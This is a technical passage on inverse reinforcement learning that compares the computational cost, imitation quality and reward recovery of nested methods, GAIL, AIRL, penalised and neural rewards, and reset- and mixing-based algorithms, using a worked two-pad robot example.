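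The probability of such records given the costs has no formula, because each decision depends on what Zurcher expected to happen later, so Rust computed it numerically. For each set of trial costs, the inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation to get the probability of replacing an engine at each mileage. The outer loop adjusts the costs to make the recorded decisions as probable as possible. Rust called this the nested fixed point algorithm, because a solution of the Bellman equation is a fixed point, a set of values that the equation leaves unchanged.

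The main difference from maximum causal entropy IRL is that Rust's likelihood gives every recorded decision the same weight, while L(θ) gives later decisions less weight. With unlimited data and a correct model, the true reward maximises both.

Other families of IRL algorithms also use an inner loop. Maximum-margin planning looks for weights under which the demonstrations outscore every alternative by a margin, and calls a planner to find the strongest alternative. Bayesian IRL computes how probable each reward is given the demonstrations, which requires a solution for every reward it considers. Junca and Leiva (2025) say in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* that the inner loop makes maximum-margin, Bayesian and maximum-entropy methods computationally demanding. Gleave and Toyer (2022) knew of Bayesian IRL being used only in fairly simple environments,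 such as small tables of states.

### Counting the operations

According to Kang, the computation for one sweep of the soft Bellman equation is proportional to the number of states times the number of actions. The number of sweeps needed to reduce the error to a fraction ε of its initial value grows like $\log(1/\epsilon)/(1-\gamma)$.

In a table with 10,000 states and 10 actions, one sweep updates 100,000 values. With γ = 0.99, each sweep removes at least 1% of the remaining error, so about 690 sweeps reduce it to a thousandth. If each action has only a few possible next states, one solution takes about 690 × 100,000 ≈ 7 × 10⁷ operations, and 1,000 reward updates take 7 × 10¹⁰. At a billion operations per second, that takes 70 seconds. The forward pass roughly doubles the time, but a problem of this size still hardly needs a better algorithm.

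If every action could lead to any of the 10,000 states, each update would have to average over all of them, and the computation would take more than a week instead of 70 seconds.

A discount factor closer to 1 also adds sweeps. Ferrall (2021), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, recounts that Rust compared monthly discount factors of 0 and 0.9999 and concluded that the data clearly rejected 0. With a factor of 0, the soft value of an action is its reward, so no inner loop is needed. With 0.9999, reducing the error to a thousandth of its initial size takes about 69,000 plain sweeps. The long horizon was practical for Rust because the state was a single number, the mileage since the last replacement. If we divide 400,000 miles into steps of 5,000, the table has 80 states and two actions, and 69,000 sweeps take about 11 million operations.

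Most robots need more than one number to describe their state. An arm with three joints has a six-dimensional state, with an angle and a speed for each joint. A grid with 10 points in each dimension has 10⁶ states, and halving the spacing multiplies that by 2⁶ = 64. The table below still uses 10 actions and γ = 0.99, and leaves out the forward pass.

| State space | States | Operations per solution | Time for 1,000 reward updates |
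| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Table from the example above | 10⁴ | 7 × 10⁷ | 70 seconds |
| Six dimensions, 10 points each | 10⁶ | 7 × 10⁹ | 2 hours |
| Six dimensions, 20 points each | 6.4 × 10⁷ | 4 × 10¹¹ | 5 days |
| Six dimensions, 100 points each | 10¹² | 7 × 10¹⁵ | 220 years |

These figures are too low. An action usually moves the arm to a position between grid points, so the solver usually averages over the corners of the surrounding cell. A six-dimensional cell has 64 corners, which increases the 2 hours in the second row to 5 days.

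A machine 1,000 times faster would cut the 220 years to 80 days, but adding a fourth joint would then multiply that time by 10,000. Kang lists workarounds such as grouping similar states or approximating the values with a neural network, and concludes that they make more problems feasible but don't change how the computation scales.

### When the dynamics are unknown

All these counts depend on the analyst knowing where each action leads. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018), a survey, therefore classes feature matching, maximum-margin planning, maximum-entropy IRL and Bayesian IRL as model-based methods.

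One option is to estimate the transition probabilities from the recordings first. Kang warns that any error in them carries through the inner loop. Suppose an observer of the robot wrongly believes that the buttons fail 10% of the time, sending the robot to the other pad. Heading for B would then be worth 0.4 times the reward on B instead of 0.5. To explain an operator who heads there 62% of the time, Rust's method would return a reward of 1.25 instead of 1.

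The alternative is to train each policy by trial and error in a simulator. If training takes a million steps and the simulator needs a millisecond for each, one run of the inner loop takes 17 minutes, and 100 reward updates take 28 hours. On a real robot that makes 10 decisions per second, the same 100 updates would take 116 days, not counting time for repairs. A million steps may be too few, since in the worst case the number of steps needed to explore grows exponentially with the length of the task.

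Simulation also makes the gradient noisy, because the analyst estimates the learner's feature counts from a finite number of runs. In the two-pad example, an estimate from 1,000 runs has a typical error of 0.009. After four updates, the difference between the expert's and the learner's counts is also down to 0.009 (see the table of updates). From then on, the analyst needs more runs per step to tell whether θ should go up or down.

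### When a fast planner makes the loop affordable

The nested approach remains practical when a planner can exploit the problem's structure. In a road network, for example, each junction offers only a few turns and every turn has a known result. Ziebart and colleagues inferred the preferences of 25 taxi drivers from 100,000 miles of GPS records in Pittsburgh. Their network had over 300,000 road segments and 900,000 transitions between them, so a full sweep takes about a millisecond at a billion operations per second.

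The planning problem changes with the destination, and the training set had roughly 1,850 trips, each ending in a different place. If every trip needed 200 sweeps, a single reward update would take more than five minutes. To save time, the method compared each recorded route only with a fixed set of reasonably good routes instead of with every possible one. On held-out trips, the model's most likely route covered 79% of the distance actually driven, against 75% for maximum-margin planning and 72% for choosing the fastest route.

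Computation falls even further for a system with linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and a quadratic reward, such as a penalty on the squared distance from a target. Ziebart and colleagues (2010) show that the soft values are then quadratic functions of the state. The backward pass therefore needs no grid and only updates one matrix at each time step. For a six-dimensional state, the matrix has 36 entries, and a 100-step task takes well under a million operations, compared with seven billion for the coarsest grid for the robot arm.

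One test used a simulated helicopter and five recordings of a noisy controller trying to hover. No reward made these imperfect flights optimal, and a controller trained by maximum-margin planning did badly. The optimal controller for the reward recovered by maximum causal entropy did at least as well as the demonstrations under the true reward, and often better.

This shortcut works only if a quadratic reward can express the task. It can express hovering at a point but not avoiding a tree, because the penalty should be high near the tree and almost zero everywhere else. A quadratic function that penalises being near the tree keeps rewarding the helicopter for flying further away.

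## Choosing the reward class and the regulariser

A neural network can represent a reward that is low near a tree and flat everywhere else. It can also represent one that is high at the states in the recordings and low everywhere else, which would fit the recordings perfectly but give a helicopter no guidance in new states. A designer who chooses such a large reward class therefore usually adds a regulariser, a penalty ψ(r) that favours some rewards over others. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) worked out how the penalty affects the final policy and used the result to build an imitation method that takes about as much computation as training one policy.

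### From a penalty to a distance

Let ρ stand for the occupancy measure without its factor of 1 − γ, so that the return of a policy is the sum of ρ(s,a)r(s,a) over all pairs, or ρ·r for short. With a penalty, IRL solves

$$\min_{r}\Big[\psi(r)+\max_{\pi}\big(H(\pi)+\rho_\pi\cdot r\big)-\rho_E\cdot r\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the value a soft-optimal policy achieves under r. The formula therefore favours a reward that has a low penalty and under which the expert does almost as well as the best policy.

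Suppose an engineer then trains a soft-optimal policy on that reward. Ho and Ermon proved that this policy is the one that minimises

$$\psi^{*}(\rho_E-\rho_\pi)-H(\pi),\qquad\text{where}\quad \psi^{*}(x)=\max_{r}\,\big[x\cdot r-\psi(r)\big].$$

The function ψ\* is the convex conjugate of ψ. For example, if r is a single number and ψ(r) = r², then xr − r² is largest at r = x/2, so ψ\*(x) = x²/4. In the theorem, x·r is the expert's lead over the learner under the reward r, so ψ\* is the maximum, over all rewards, of the expert's lead minus the penalty ψ(r).

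The proof uses one function of an occupancy measure and a reward:

$$L(\rho,r)=H(\rho)+(\rho-\rho_E)\cdot r+\psi(r).$$

IRL finds the r that minimises the maximum of L over ρ, while the policy in the theorem has the ρ that maximises the minimum of L over r. The possible occupancy measures form a bounded convex set, since they are the non-negative solutions of linear equations that balance arrivals and visits in each state. L is strictly concave in ρ, and convex in r if ψ is convex. By a standard minimax theorem, the order of the minimum and maximum then makes no difference, so this r and ρ form a saddle point, where each is a best response to the other. Training on the recovered r means maximising L over ρ with r fixed. Strict concavity allows only one maximum, so the trained policy must be the one in the theorem.

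An engineer who only wants the policy can therefore skip the search for a reward and directly minimise the distance that the penalty determines.

### No penalty

If ψ is constant and the learner's occupancy measure differs from the expert's, some reward gives the expert a higher return, and scaling up that reward widens the gap without limit. ψ\* is therefore infinite unless the two occupancy measures are equal, so the learner has to match the expert exactly.

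Matching the expert's occupancy measure exactly does not fully determine the learner's policy. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) proves that two policies with the same occupancy measure agree in every state they visit but may differ elsewhere. The difference is harmless for a robot working alone in the same environment. In a game with several players, an opponent can steer the learner into the unvisited states and exploit it there.

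The bigger problem is that nobody has the expert's exact occupancy measure. An operator who makes four recorded choices on pad B has a 15% chance of pressing stay all four times, and a learner that matched this record exactly could never leave B. In larger tasks, the recordings leave out almost all state-action pairs. One of Ho and Ermon's tasks uses a simulated humanoid whose state consists of 376 numbers. Their smallest dataset for it had 80 recordings of about 50 steps each, or roughly 4,000 state-action pairs. Under exact matching, the humanoid could do nothing outside those pairs.

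### Weighted sums of features

A designer can instead set the penalty to zero for rewards in a chosen class and to infinity for all others. Then ψ\* is the largest amount by which the expert's expected total reward exceeds the learner's under any reward in the class.

The largest lead is easy to compute for two classes of reward, both made up of weighted sums of features. If the weight vector has length at most 1, the largest lead is the distance between the expert's and the learner's feature counts, which Abbeel and Ng's algorithm also reduces. If the weights are instead non-negative and add up to 1, the largest lead is the expert's lead on the single feature where the learner is furthest behind. Umar Syed and Robert Schapire used this second class in 2007. A formula gives the worst reward in both cases, so nearly all the computation goes into training the policy. Ho and colleagues had already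 used both classes to train neural-network policies in environments with hundreds of observed variables.

These methods fail when no reward in the class explains the expert. Suppose the only feature is "on pad B", and the expert heads for B 62% of the time from A but 75% of the time from B. The expert's discounted count of B is 0.665. Heading for B 66.5% of the time from both pads gives the highest entropy of any policy with that count, so the algorithm returns that policy however many recordings it gets. If the class limits the weight to 1, the learner can't match even the count, because a count of 0.665 requires a weight of 1.37.

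### The adversarial penalty

Ho and Ermon wanted to allow complicated rewards without demanding an exact match. Written for rewards, their penalty is

$$\psi_{GA}(r)=\sum_{s,a}\rho_E(s,a)\big[r(s,a)-\log(1-e^{-r(s,a)})\big]$$

if all rewards are positive, and infinite otherwise. It is lowest when everything the expert does earns log 2, about 0.693, and rises steeply as the reward for something the expert does approaches zero.

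Substituting $D=1-e^{-r}$ shows where this odd formula comes from. The contribution of one state-action pair to the conjugate is

$$(\rho_E-\rho_\pi)\,r-\rho_E\big[r-\log(1-e^{-r})\big]=\rho_E\log D+\rho_\pi\log(1-D).$$

The right-hand side is the usual score for a discriminator, a classifier that estimates the probability D that a pair came from the expert rather than the learner. ψ\* is therefore the best score any discriminator can achieve. The best discriminator sets $D=\rho_E/(\rho_E+\rho_\pi)$, and its score equals the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, up to constants. This divergence is zero only when the two are equal and finite when they differ, so a pair missing from the recordings no longer rules out a policy.

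The learner's task is thus to produce behaviour that a classifier cannot distinguish from the expert's. Generative adversarial networks, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, produce realistic images in the same way. The resulting method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record what it does.
2. Adjust the discriminator slightly to raise log D on the expert's data and log(1 − D) on the learner's.
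3. Improve the policy slightly, using −log(1 − D) as the reward.

For step 3, Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how much each update can change the policy. The reward changes after every update, so GAIL never fully solves the reinforcement learning problem for any one reward.

### GAIL on nine control tasks

The table shows the results from 2016 for the smallest dataset in each task. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0% and the expert gets 100%. Each recording has about 50 steps.

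| Task | Recordings | Behavioural cloning | Feature matching | GAIL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cartpole | 1 | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| Acrobot | 1 | 56% | 54% | 98% |
| Mountain Car | 1 | 62% | 98% | 97% |
| Reacher | 4 | 82% | – | −61% |
| Half-Cheetah | 4 | −4% | 21% | 101% |
| Hopper | 4 | 1% | 100% | 101% |
| Walker | 4 | 0% | 54% | 73% |
| Ant | 4 | 39% | −46% | 76% |
| Humanoid | 80 | 13% | 53% | 107% |

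Behavioural cloning improved with more data, reaching 84% on Half-Cheetah with 25 recordings, but feature matching often did not. On Humanoid, feature matching scored 54% with 240 recordings, almost the same as with 80, as one would expect if the features could not describe the expert's behaviour. On Ant, it did worse than random with every dataset.

GAIL did badly only on Reacher, a task in which a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. A small entropy bonus raised its score from −61% to 28%, still far below cloning's.

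GAIL needed few recordings but a lot of interaction with the environment. On Half-Cheetah, it trained for 25 million steps to imitate 200 recorded ones. A real robot that makes 10 decisions per second would need about a month for that. Ho and Ermon acknowledge that GAIL needed about as much interaction as TRPO had needed to train the expert from the true reward, but they expected that starting from a cloned policy would shorten the training considerably. A nested method that trains a new policy from scratch for each of 100 rewards would need far more interaction than GAIL did.

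### Perfect imitation can erase the reward

Ho and Ermon left out the entropy term on every task except Reacher, so on those tasks the learner was trained only to match the expert. If it succeeds, the best discriminator outputs 1/2 for every state and action, and the reward −log(1 − D) is log 2 everywhere.

Suppose GAIL has trained the two-pad robot to head for B with probability 0.622, exactly as the operator does. The engineer saves the final reward, which is 0.693 for each button on each pad. A soft-optimal policy trained on it presses each button half the time, whether or not anyone swaps the buttons. Without an entropy bonus, this reward gives no more guidance than a zero reward. Although GAIL has imitated the operator perfectly, only the policy is worth keeping.

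Such a constant can do harm in a task that can end early, because an agent that receives 0.693 for every step will try to keep the task going as long as possible, whether or not the expert did.

An entropy term preserves some of the reward but makes the imitation less accurate. With an entropy weight of 1, the robot's learner settles at heading for B only 55% of the time, because the entropy bonus pulls it towards random choices. The discriminator can still tell it from the operator, so the four rewards differ:

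| | A, stay | A, move | B, stay | B, move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward with entropy weight 1 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Reward with no entropy term | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

As the entropy weight shrinks, the imitation improves and the differences between the rewards shrink in proportion. With a weight of 0.001, one of the values tried on Reacher, staying on B would earn only 0.0006 more than staying on A. A trained neural network's random errors would probably hide this difference. Even if they didn't, dividing the difference by the entropy weight would only give roughly the least-squares reward described earlier, which transferred poorly.

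### Other divergences

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is an f-divergence, a measure that compares two distributions through the ratio of their probabilities. Ho and Ermon show how to construct a penalty for many f-divergences from a classification loss φ, which can be any strictly decreasing convex function. The classifier gives each pair a score x. Its loss is φ(x) if the pair came from the expert and φ(−x) if it came from the learner, and the learner's reward is φ(−x). The logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-x})$, gives GAIL. The exponential loss, $e^{-x}$, gives the squared Hellinger distance and a reward of $\sqrt{\rho_E/\rho_\pi}$.

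Changing the convex loss φ does not prevent the reward from becoming constant. When the learner and expert visit each state-action pair equally often, the classifier's expected loss on a pair is proportional to φ(x) + φ(−x), where x is its output. Because φ is convex, this sum is smallest at x = 0, so the reward is φ(0) on every pair.

Later methods, including IQ-Learn, penalise the square of the reward. With a penalty of strength α, the conjugate is a multiple of the chi-squared divergence:

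$$\psi(r)=\alpha\sum_{s,a}\rho_E\,r^2,\qquad \psi^{*}(\rho_E-\rho_\pi)=\frac{1}{4\alpha}\sum_{s,a}\frac{(\rho_E-\rho_\pi)^2}{\rho_E},\qquad r=\frac{\rho_E-\rho_\pi}{2\alpha\,\rho_E}.$$

No classifier is needed. The value of α sets how closely the learner must follow the expert. With an entropy weight of 1, the robot heads for B about 55% of the time when α = 1 and 61% when α = 0.1. As α approaches zero, the imitation becomes exact and the reward approaches the same least-squares reward as before. Here the differences between rewards stay large, because the weaker penalty lets the reward grow as the mismatch shrinks.

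This penalty does not cover state-action pairs missing from the recordings. Where ρ_E = 0, the reward can fall without limit, so the algorithm can punish the learner arbitrarily hard for doing something the expert had no occasion to do. Averaging the squared reward over the learner's data as well keeps the reward between −1/α and 1/α.

### Separating the reward from the potential

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the discriminator so that a perfect match no longer erases the reward. Their method, adversarial IRL (AIRL), uses

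$$D(s,a,s')=\frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')}+\pi(a\mid s)},\qquad f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s),$$

where π is the learner's current policy and neural networks represent g and h. The training loop is otherwise almost the same as GAIL's. The learner's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π. Maximising this on average means maximising f plus an entropy bonus.

When the policy matches the expert perfectly, D is again 1/2, but this now implies that f = log π, the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. Used alone as the reward, log π transferred no better than a clone. AIRL tries to do better by splitting f into a reward g and a potential h, which the engineer discards after training, keeping only g.

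For the robot, the correct split has g = 0 on A and 1 on B, with h equal to the soft values, 1.948 and 2.948. For the move from A to B, f = 0 + 0.5 × 2.948 − 1.948 = −0.474, which is the logarithm of 0.622. The other three transitions also match. Here g is the true reward, so it transfers correctly.

Fu and colleagues tested this on small random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where only state 0 had a reward. When g depended only on the state, AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant. When g could also depend on the action, AIRL returned a shaped reward, and a policy trained on that reward under new dynamics did only slightly better than random.

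They also trained a simulated four-legged ant to run, then shrank and disabled two of its legs. Trained on the state-only reward, the damaged ant learned to turn and crawl forward with its remaining legs. It scored 130, compared with 316 when trained on the true reward and −59 when it reused the policy that GAIL had learned on the healthy ant.

### When AIRL finds the true reward

Kang proves that AIRL recovers the reward up to a constant under four conditions and shows what goes wrong without each.

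The reward must depend only on the state, and so must g. If g can also depend on the action, then for any h there is a g that makes f equal to log π. If h = 0, for example, that g is log π itself. Restricting g to the state worsens imitation when the true reward also depends on the action. The standard reward for Half-Cheetah, for example, includes a penalty for large actions, which no function of the state can express. When Fu and colleagues tested imitation on this task without changing the environment, AIRL scored 1,840 with an unrestricted reward and 892 with a state-only one, compared with 1,811 for the expert.

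The environment must be deterministic. Suppose the robot's buttons fail 10% of the time. After the operator presses move on A, the correct h makes f 0.5 larger if the robot lands on B than if it stays on A. The probability of pressing move is the same in both cases, so f cannot equal the logarithm of that probability in both. Kang describes a 2024 variant by Zhan, Wu and colleagues that replaces h(s′) with its average under a learned model of the environment. This removes the contradiction, but the environment must still meet the stronger condition given earlier for random transitions.

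The recordings must cover a connected environment, as defined by the decomposability condition described earlier. Suppose the robot starts each day in a depot, can go from there to A or B, and never returns to the depot. The depot then appears only as a current state, so the data determine g − h there but not g itself. The robot that alternates between day and night shifts also violates the condition, because the algorithm can add one constant to h for day and another for night, then adjust g to compensate.

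Finally, training must reach the exact saddle point, where the learner matches the expert and the discriminator is optimal. If the discriminator is optimal but the learner is still training, f also includes the logarithm of how many times more often the expert visits each state than the learner does. If the robot still presses buttons at random, for example, B appears to be worth 1.30 more than A instead of 1.

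Adversarial training often fails to reach this point. Kang notes that the alternating updates can fail to converge or settle in the wrong place. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization*, left AIRL out of their comparisons because it consistently performed poorly despite extensive tuning, and cite two other groups that had similar trouble. The design of the discriminator also matters. An earlier discriminator, which classified whole trajectories instead of single steps, overfitted easily and failed on all but the simplest of four tasks when Fu and colleagues implemented it.

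### How much data a linear reward needs

A designer who has good features can fit a weighted sum of them instead of using adversarial networks. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that with d features, n recordings, an entropy weight of 1 and deterministic dynamics, the squared error in the weights is at most of the order of d/n if some weights explain the expert exactly. They also prove that no estimator can improve on d/n by more than logarithmic factors. Earlier guarantees, for how well the reward fits the expert, shrank only like $1/\sqrt n$, so halving the bound took four times as many recordings instead of twice as many.

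For the robot whose only feature is "on pad B", the squared error of the estimated weight is about 17/N after N recorded choices. The typical error is therefore 0.41 after 100 choices and 0.04 after 10,000, for a true weight of 1.

The theorem measures errors by how much they affect behaviour. A combination of weights that hardly changes the expert's choices can therefore be far from its true value and add little to the measured error, even though it may matter a great deal in another environment. If a combination has no effect at all, the guarantee doesn't cover it.

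The guarantee holds even if the expert has not visited every state. If the features are wrong, the estimate still approaches the best weights in the class at a similar rate, but those weights may imitate the expert poorly.

Behavioural cloning achieves the same d/n rate when the logarithm of the policy is, up to normalisation, a weighted sum of d features. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour conclude that, computation aside, IRL is the better choice when the reward is simpler than the policy. For a robot finding its charger in a maze, one number may describe the reward, while the policy needs a separate instruction at each junction. Cloning is better when an operator follows a simple rule that no simple reward explains.

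When the dynamics are random, the min-max problem at the start of this discussion remains convex for linear rewards, but maximising the likelihood of the recorded actions is generally not a convex problem. The two objectives differ by a term that measures how lucky the expert was in the recorded transitions, which averages to zero only with unlimited data. Maximising the likelihood may make better use of the recordings, but the likelihood can have local optima. It is an open question whether any practical algorithm can be both statistically optimal and fast in this case.

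### Neural rewards

With a neural-network reward, the fitting problem is no longer convex, even in a deterministic environment. Zhang and colleagues show that if the network is wide enough, any point where training settles is still close to a global optimum. They study a network with one hidden layer of m units and train only the weights leading into that layer. When m is very large, training changes each unit's weights so little that the output is almost linear in them. The objective then has almost the same shape as for a linear reward, with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$.

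Their algorithm alternates single updates of the soft values, the policy and the reward, with a smaller step size for the reward so that the policy can keep up. They prove that it reaches an error of ε within about $1/\varepsilon^8$ iterations, so halving the error may take 256 times as many. They also prove that about $1/\varepsilon^4$ reward updates suffice for a nested version, but each needs more soft-value updates than the one before, so the total is again about $1/\varepsilon^8$.

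A global optimum of the likelihood may still be a shaped reward such as log π. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume that the reward of one action is known, as with an anchor, and conclude that their method can recover the true reward. But their inequality bounds only the difference in likelihood between the true and the estimated reward, which would be zero for log π as well. Their formula for the number of recordings needed is also hard to believe. The number falls with the square of the width, and is less than one for 100,000 units, γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 and 95% confidence.

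The experiments used two hidden layers of 64 units, much narrower than the theory requires. Given a single recording per task, the method reached 91% of the expert's score on Hopper, 99.5% on Half-Cheetah, 97% on Walker and 83% on Ant. GAIL reached 77%, 64%, 19% and 19% respectively. These scores measure imitation in the original environment, not whether the learned rewards would transfer.

The table compares the choices. The last column gives the probability that the two-pad robot heads for B after someone swaps the buttons and an engineer retrains it on the recovered reward.

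| Choice | Computation | Imitation | Reward recovered | Heads for B after the swap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any reward, no penalty | One full solution per reward tried, with the nested method | Exact with unlimited data, poor with little | Any reward that fits | Anything between 0 and 1 |
| Weighted sum of features | Reward step is cheap and the min-max problem is convex | Only as good as the features | The weights, unless a combination of features equals a shaping term | 0.622 with "on pad B" |
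| Weak squared penalty with entropy term | Reward step has a formula | Slightly too random | Close to the smallest reward that fits | 0.43 |
| GAIL without entropy term | About the same as training one policy | At least 73% of expert on eight of nine tasks | A constant | 0.5 |
| AIRL, reward of state and action | Similar to GAIL | Similar to GAIL | log π plus unknown shaping | Anything between 0 and 1 |
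| AIRL, state-only reward | Similar to GAIL | Worse if the true reward depends on actions | True reward plus a constant, under four conditions | 0.622 |
| Neural reward fitted by likelihood | Up to about 1/ε⁸ steps for very wide networks | 83 to 99.5% of expert on four tasks | Any reward that fits, unless an anchor is known | Anything between 0 and 1 without an anchor |

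## Making the inner loop cheaper

GAIL avoids fully solving the inner problem for each reward, but it still needs a great deal of interaction with the environment, and much of that interaction is spent trying behaviour that looks nothing like the expert's. The expert's recordings show which states a good policy visits, so several recent methods use them to guide the search for a policy as well as the search for a reward.

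### A tree with one reward

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) prove that an unguided search can take exponentially long. In their example, the agent walks down a tree for $T$ steps, picking one of $k$ branches at each. The expert always takes the leftmost branch. Every candidate reward is 1 on a single leaf and 0 everywhere else, so the learner can't tell on the way down whether it is getting closer. Standard IRL needs on the order of $k^T$ interactions to get half the expert's reward.

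With 20 steps and three actions, the tree has $3^{20}$ leaves, or about 3.5 billion. A simulator that needs a millisecond per step would take more than two years to visit them all, and the nested method may have to repeat the search with the next reward.

Behavioural cloning would solve this tree from a single recording. IRL does badly because only its outer loop uses the recordings, so the inner loop searches without their guidance.

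### Starting where the expert has been

Suppose the learner can start in any state from the recordings. It starts one step above the expert's leaf, tries all three actions and finds the one that earns the reward. Then it starts two steps above the leaf and tries all three actions again, finishing each trial with the action it has already found. Working back to the top of the tree this way takes 60 trials, or 630 steps.

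Swamy and colleagues turn this idea into two algorithms. Moment matching by dynamic programming (MMDP) works backwards from the last time step. At each step it places the learner in states that the expert visited at that time, tries random actions and follows the policies it has already chosen for the later steps. It picks the policy for the current step that compares best with the expert under the least favourable reward in the class. MMDP therefore produces a separate policy for every time step, which is awkward for long tasks. No-regret moment matching (NRMM) trains a single policy instead. It starts from a recorded state at a random time, takes a random action and then follows the current policy to the end.

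Both algorithms need at most on the order of

$$\frac{T^3k^2}{\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{|\Pi||\mathcal R|}{\delta}$$

interactions per iteration, where ε is the allowed training error, δ is the allowed probability of failure, and |Π| and |R| are the numbers of candidate policies and rewards. For 20 steps and three actions, $T^3k^2$ is only 72,000.

The drawback is that a training error of $\epsilon$ can become a loss of $\epsilon T^2$ when the policy runs from the real start. Suppose a learner makes a mistake on the first of 20 steps with probability 0.2, and if it does, it can't recover and loses 1 on every step. Its expected loss is 0.2 × 20 = 4. NRMM starts at the first step in only one run out of 20, so the average training error is 0.01, and 0.01 × 20² = 4. If every run started at the beginning, the same policy would have a training error of 0.2, so the resets make its mistake harder to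 notice.

This drawback also weakens the bound on interactions. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.5 over 20 steps, ε has to be 0.00125. For the tree, the bound for all 20 iterations of MMDP is then about 4 × 10¹³ steps, far more than visiting every leaf would take. If we ignore the unstated constants, the bound is lower than the number of steps exhaustive search takes only for tasks of about 30 steps or more. For a 50-step task, the bound is about 10¹⁷ steps, while the tree has 7 × 10²³ leaves.

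Behavioural cloning can also lose $\epsilon T^2$, and it needs no interaction. MMDP can still do better because it tests each choice together with the policies that will follow it. Swamy and colleagues give an example with three rows, where the agent earns a reward in the top two and the expert stays in the middle. Suppose the policy for the second of 20 steps slips down a row 20% of the time. Cloning copies the expert and goes straight on the first step, which loses 3.8 in reward on average. MMDP observes the slips and moves up first, so a slip only takes the agent back to the middle row.

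Their practical algorithm, FILTER, begins each rollout at a recorded state with probability $\alpha$ and at the real start otherwise. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 gives NRMM, and setting it to 0 gives ordinary adversarial IRL. The final loss is at most the smaller of $\epsilon T^2$ and $\epsilon' T$, where $\epsilon'$ is the training error from the real start. However, there is no proof that training on a mixture of starts makes either error small.

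In the experiments, each learner had 25 recordings, and in the locomotion tasks a random action sometimes replaced the one the learner chose. Without these random actions, cloning already matched the expert. FILTER found good policies much faster than an improved version of GAIL in four of five environments. Starting from recorded states half the time worked best for locomotion, but a four-legged robot in a maze did best when it always started from them.

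The strongest maze results came from combining resets with policy updates that used the expert's data, according to *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Swamy and colleagues, 2024). With resets alone, FILTER earned no reward in the mazes.

FILTER also needs a simulator that can start in any chosen state, which is rarely possible with a real robot. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot learning a backflip, which can't start a practice run upside down in mid-air.

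### Mixing the expert's data with the learner's

Ren and colleagues remove the need for resets by relaxing the inner loop's goal. The learner only has to do about as well as the expert on average over the rewards that the outer loop proposes, rather than find the best policy for each one. The outer loop looks for rewards under which the expert outperforms the learner by a large margin. If the average margin is small even under those rewards, it must also be small under the true reward, as long as the true reward is in the class the outer loop searches. So if a proposed reward gives 1 at the expert's leaf and 2 at some distant leaf, the learner can safely ignore the distant one.

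The HyPE algorithm trains the learner on a mixture of its own steps and the expert's. The expert's steps give the learner examples of high reward from the beginning, so it needs to explore less. HyPER also uses the mixture to learn a model of the environment. It then starts practice runs from recorded states inside that model, where resets are easy.

The guarantees again contain a factor of $T^2$. After M inner updates, HyPE's loss relative to the expert is at most on the order of $T^2/\sqrt M$, plus a term for the outer loop. This bound requires, among other things, that applying the Bellman equation to any Q-function in the chosen class gives another function in the class, which is hard to check for a neural network. HyPER's loss is at most $T^2(\epsilon_\pi+2\sqrt{\epsilon_M})$ plus a similar outer-loop term, where $\epsilon_\pi$ and $\epsilon_M$ are the average errors in choosing the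 policy and the model. With $T=20$ steps, a model error of 0.0001 alone allows a loss of 8.

HyPE and HyPER both learned simulated locomotion faster than FILTER and the other baselines. HyPER needed 150,000 steps, while the other methods ran for a million. In the large maze, HyPE made some progress but did worse than cloning unless Ren and colleagues added resets. HyPER needed no resets in the real environment to beat cloning, and it matched cloning with about a tenth of the interaction that HyPE with resets required.

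Wu and colleagues tested a simpler form of mixing, which only adds the expert's steps to the learner's stored experience. On four locomotion tasks, the learner reached 90% of the expert's score in 140 to 299 iterations of 5,000 steps each. Without the expert's steps, it needed 331 iterations on one task and did not reach that score in the allotted time on the other three.

Mixing does not completely remove the exploration problem. In the tree, a learner that has seen the expert's path can still overestimate the value of branches it has never tried, and would have to try each one to correct its estimates. Wu and colleagues therefore use pessimistic estimates, which assign low values to actions outside the data. Offline reinforcement learning, which trains policies on fixed datasets, already has algorithms that do this, and any of them can serve as the inner loop. The learner still runs its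 policy and adds the results to the data, so it can learn to recover from its own mistakes. Wu and colleagues found that algorithms that did well in ordinary offline learning also tended to do well inside IRL.

Pessimism suits imitation because the goal is to follow the expert's path, so the learner doesn't need to find better routes that the recordings don't show. But pessimism also limits what the learner finds out about the rest of the environment, so a reward fitted this way may have had little testing in the states that matter if the dynamics change.

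### Shaping the reward to shorten planning

Potential shaping, which makes the true reward hard to identify, can also save computation. Suppose the planner has a rough estimate $\hat V$ of the soft values $V$. Shaping the candidate reward with $\Phi=-\hat V$ leaves the soft-optimal policy unchanged and changes the soft values to $V-\hat V$. If the estimate is good, these new values are small and the planner has little left to compute.

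With γ = 0.99 and values of up to 100, solving the soft Bellman equation to within 0.1 takes about 690 sweeps. Starting from a guess within 1 of the right values reduces this to about 230. A good guess also helps a planner that looks only h steps ahead, because the steps it ignores can change the values by at most $\gamma^h$ times the largest error in the guess. With a perfect guess, the shaped reward is log π and no planning is needed.

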